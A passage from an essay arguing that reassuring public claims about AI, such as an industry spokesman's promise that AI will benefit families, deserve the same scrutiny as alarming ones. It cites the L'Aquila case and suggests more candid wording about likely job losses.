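Reassuring claims about AI need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. In the interview in which he criticised doomers, Lehane said that the industry must explain to people why AI will be "really good for them, for their families and for society writ large". The foreseeable harm is less dramatic than a firebomb attack, but a translator who believes him may not retrain in time, and a legislator may decide that no new rules are needed. Because nobody is likely to trace such losses to an interview, it is easier to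 be careless when reassuring people than when alarming them.

Lehane may well believe what he said, but he works for a company that sells the product. His claim is also too broad for any evidence to support, since society can gain from a technology while particular families lose. The third question needs adapting for reassurance, which rarely provokes violence. A reassuring speaker should instead tell people how to protect themselves if the reassurance proves wrong. The experts in L'Aquila could have done this by advising families to keep sleeping outside.

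Saying nothing would also leave people less informed about real benefits. Lehane could describe them without promising that everybody will share in them: "I expect AI to help most people. Some will lose their jobs, and I can't tell you yet which ones or how many. If your work is mostly writing or translation, plan for the possibility that there will be less of it."
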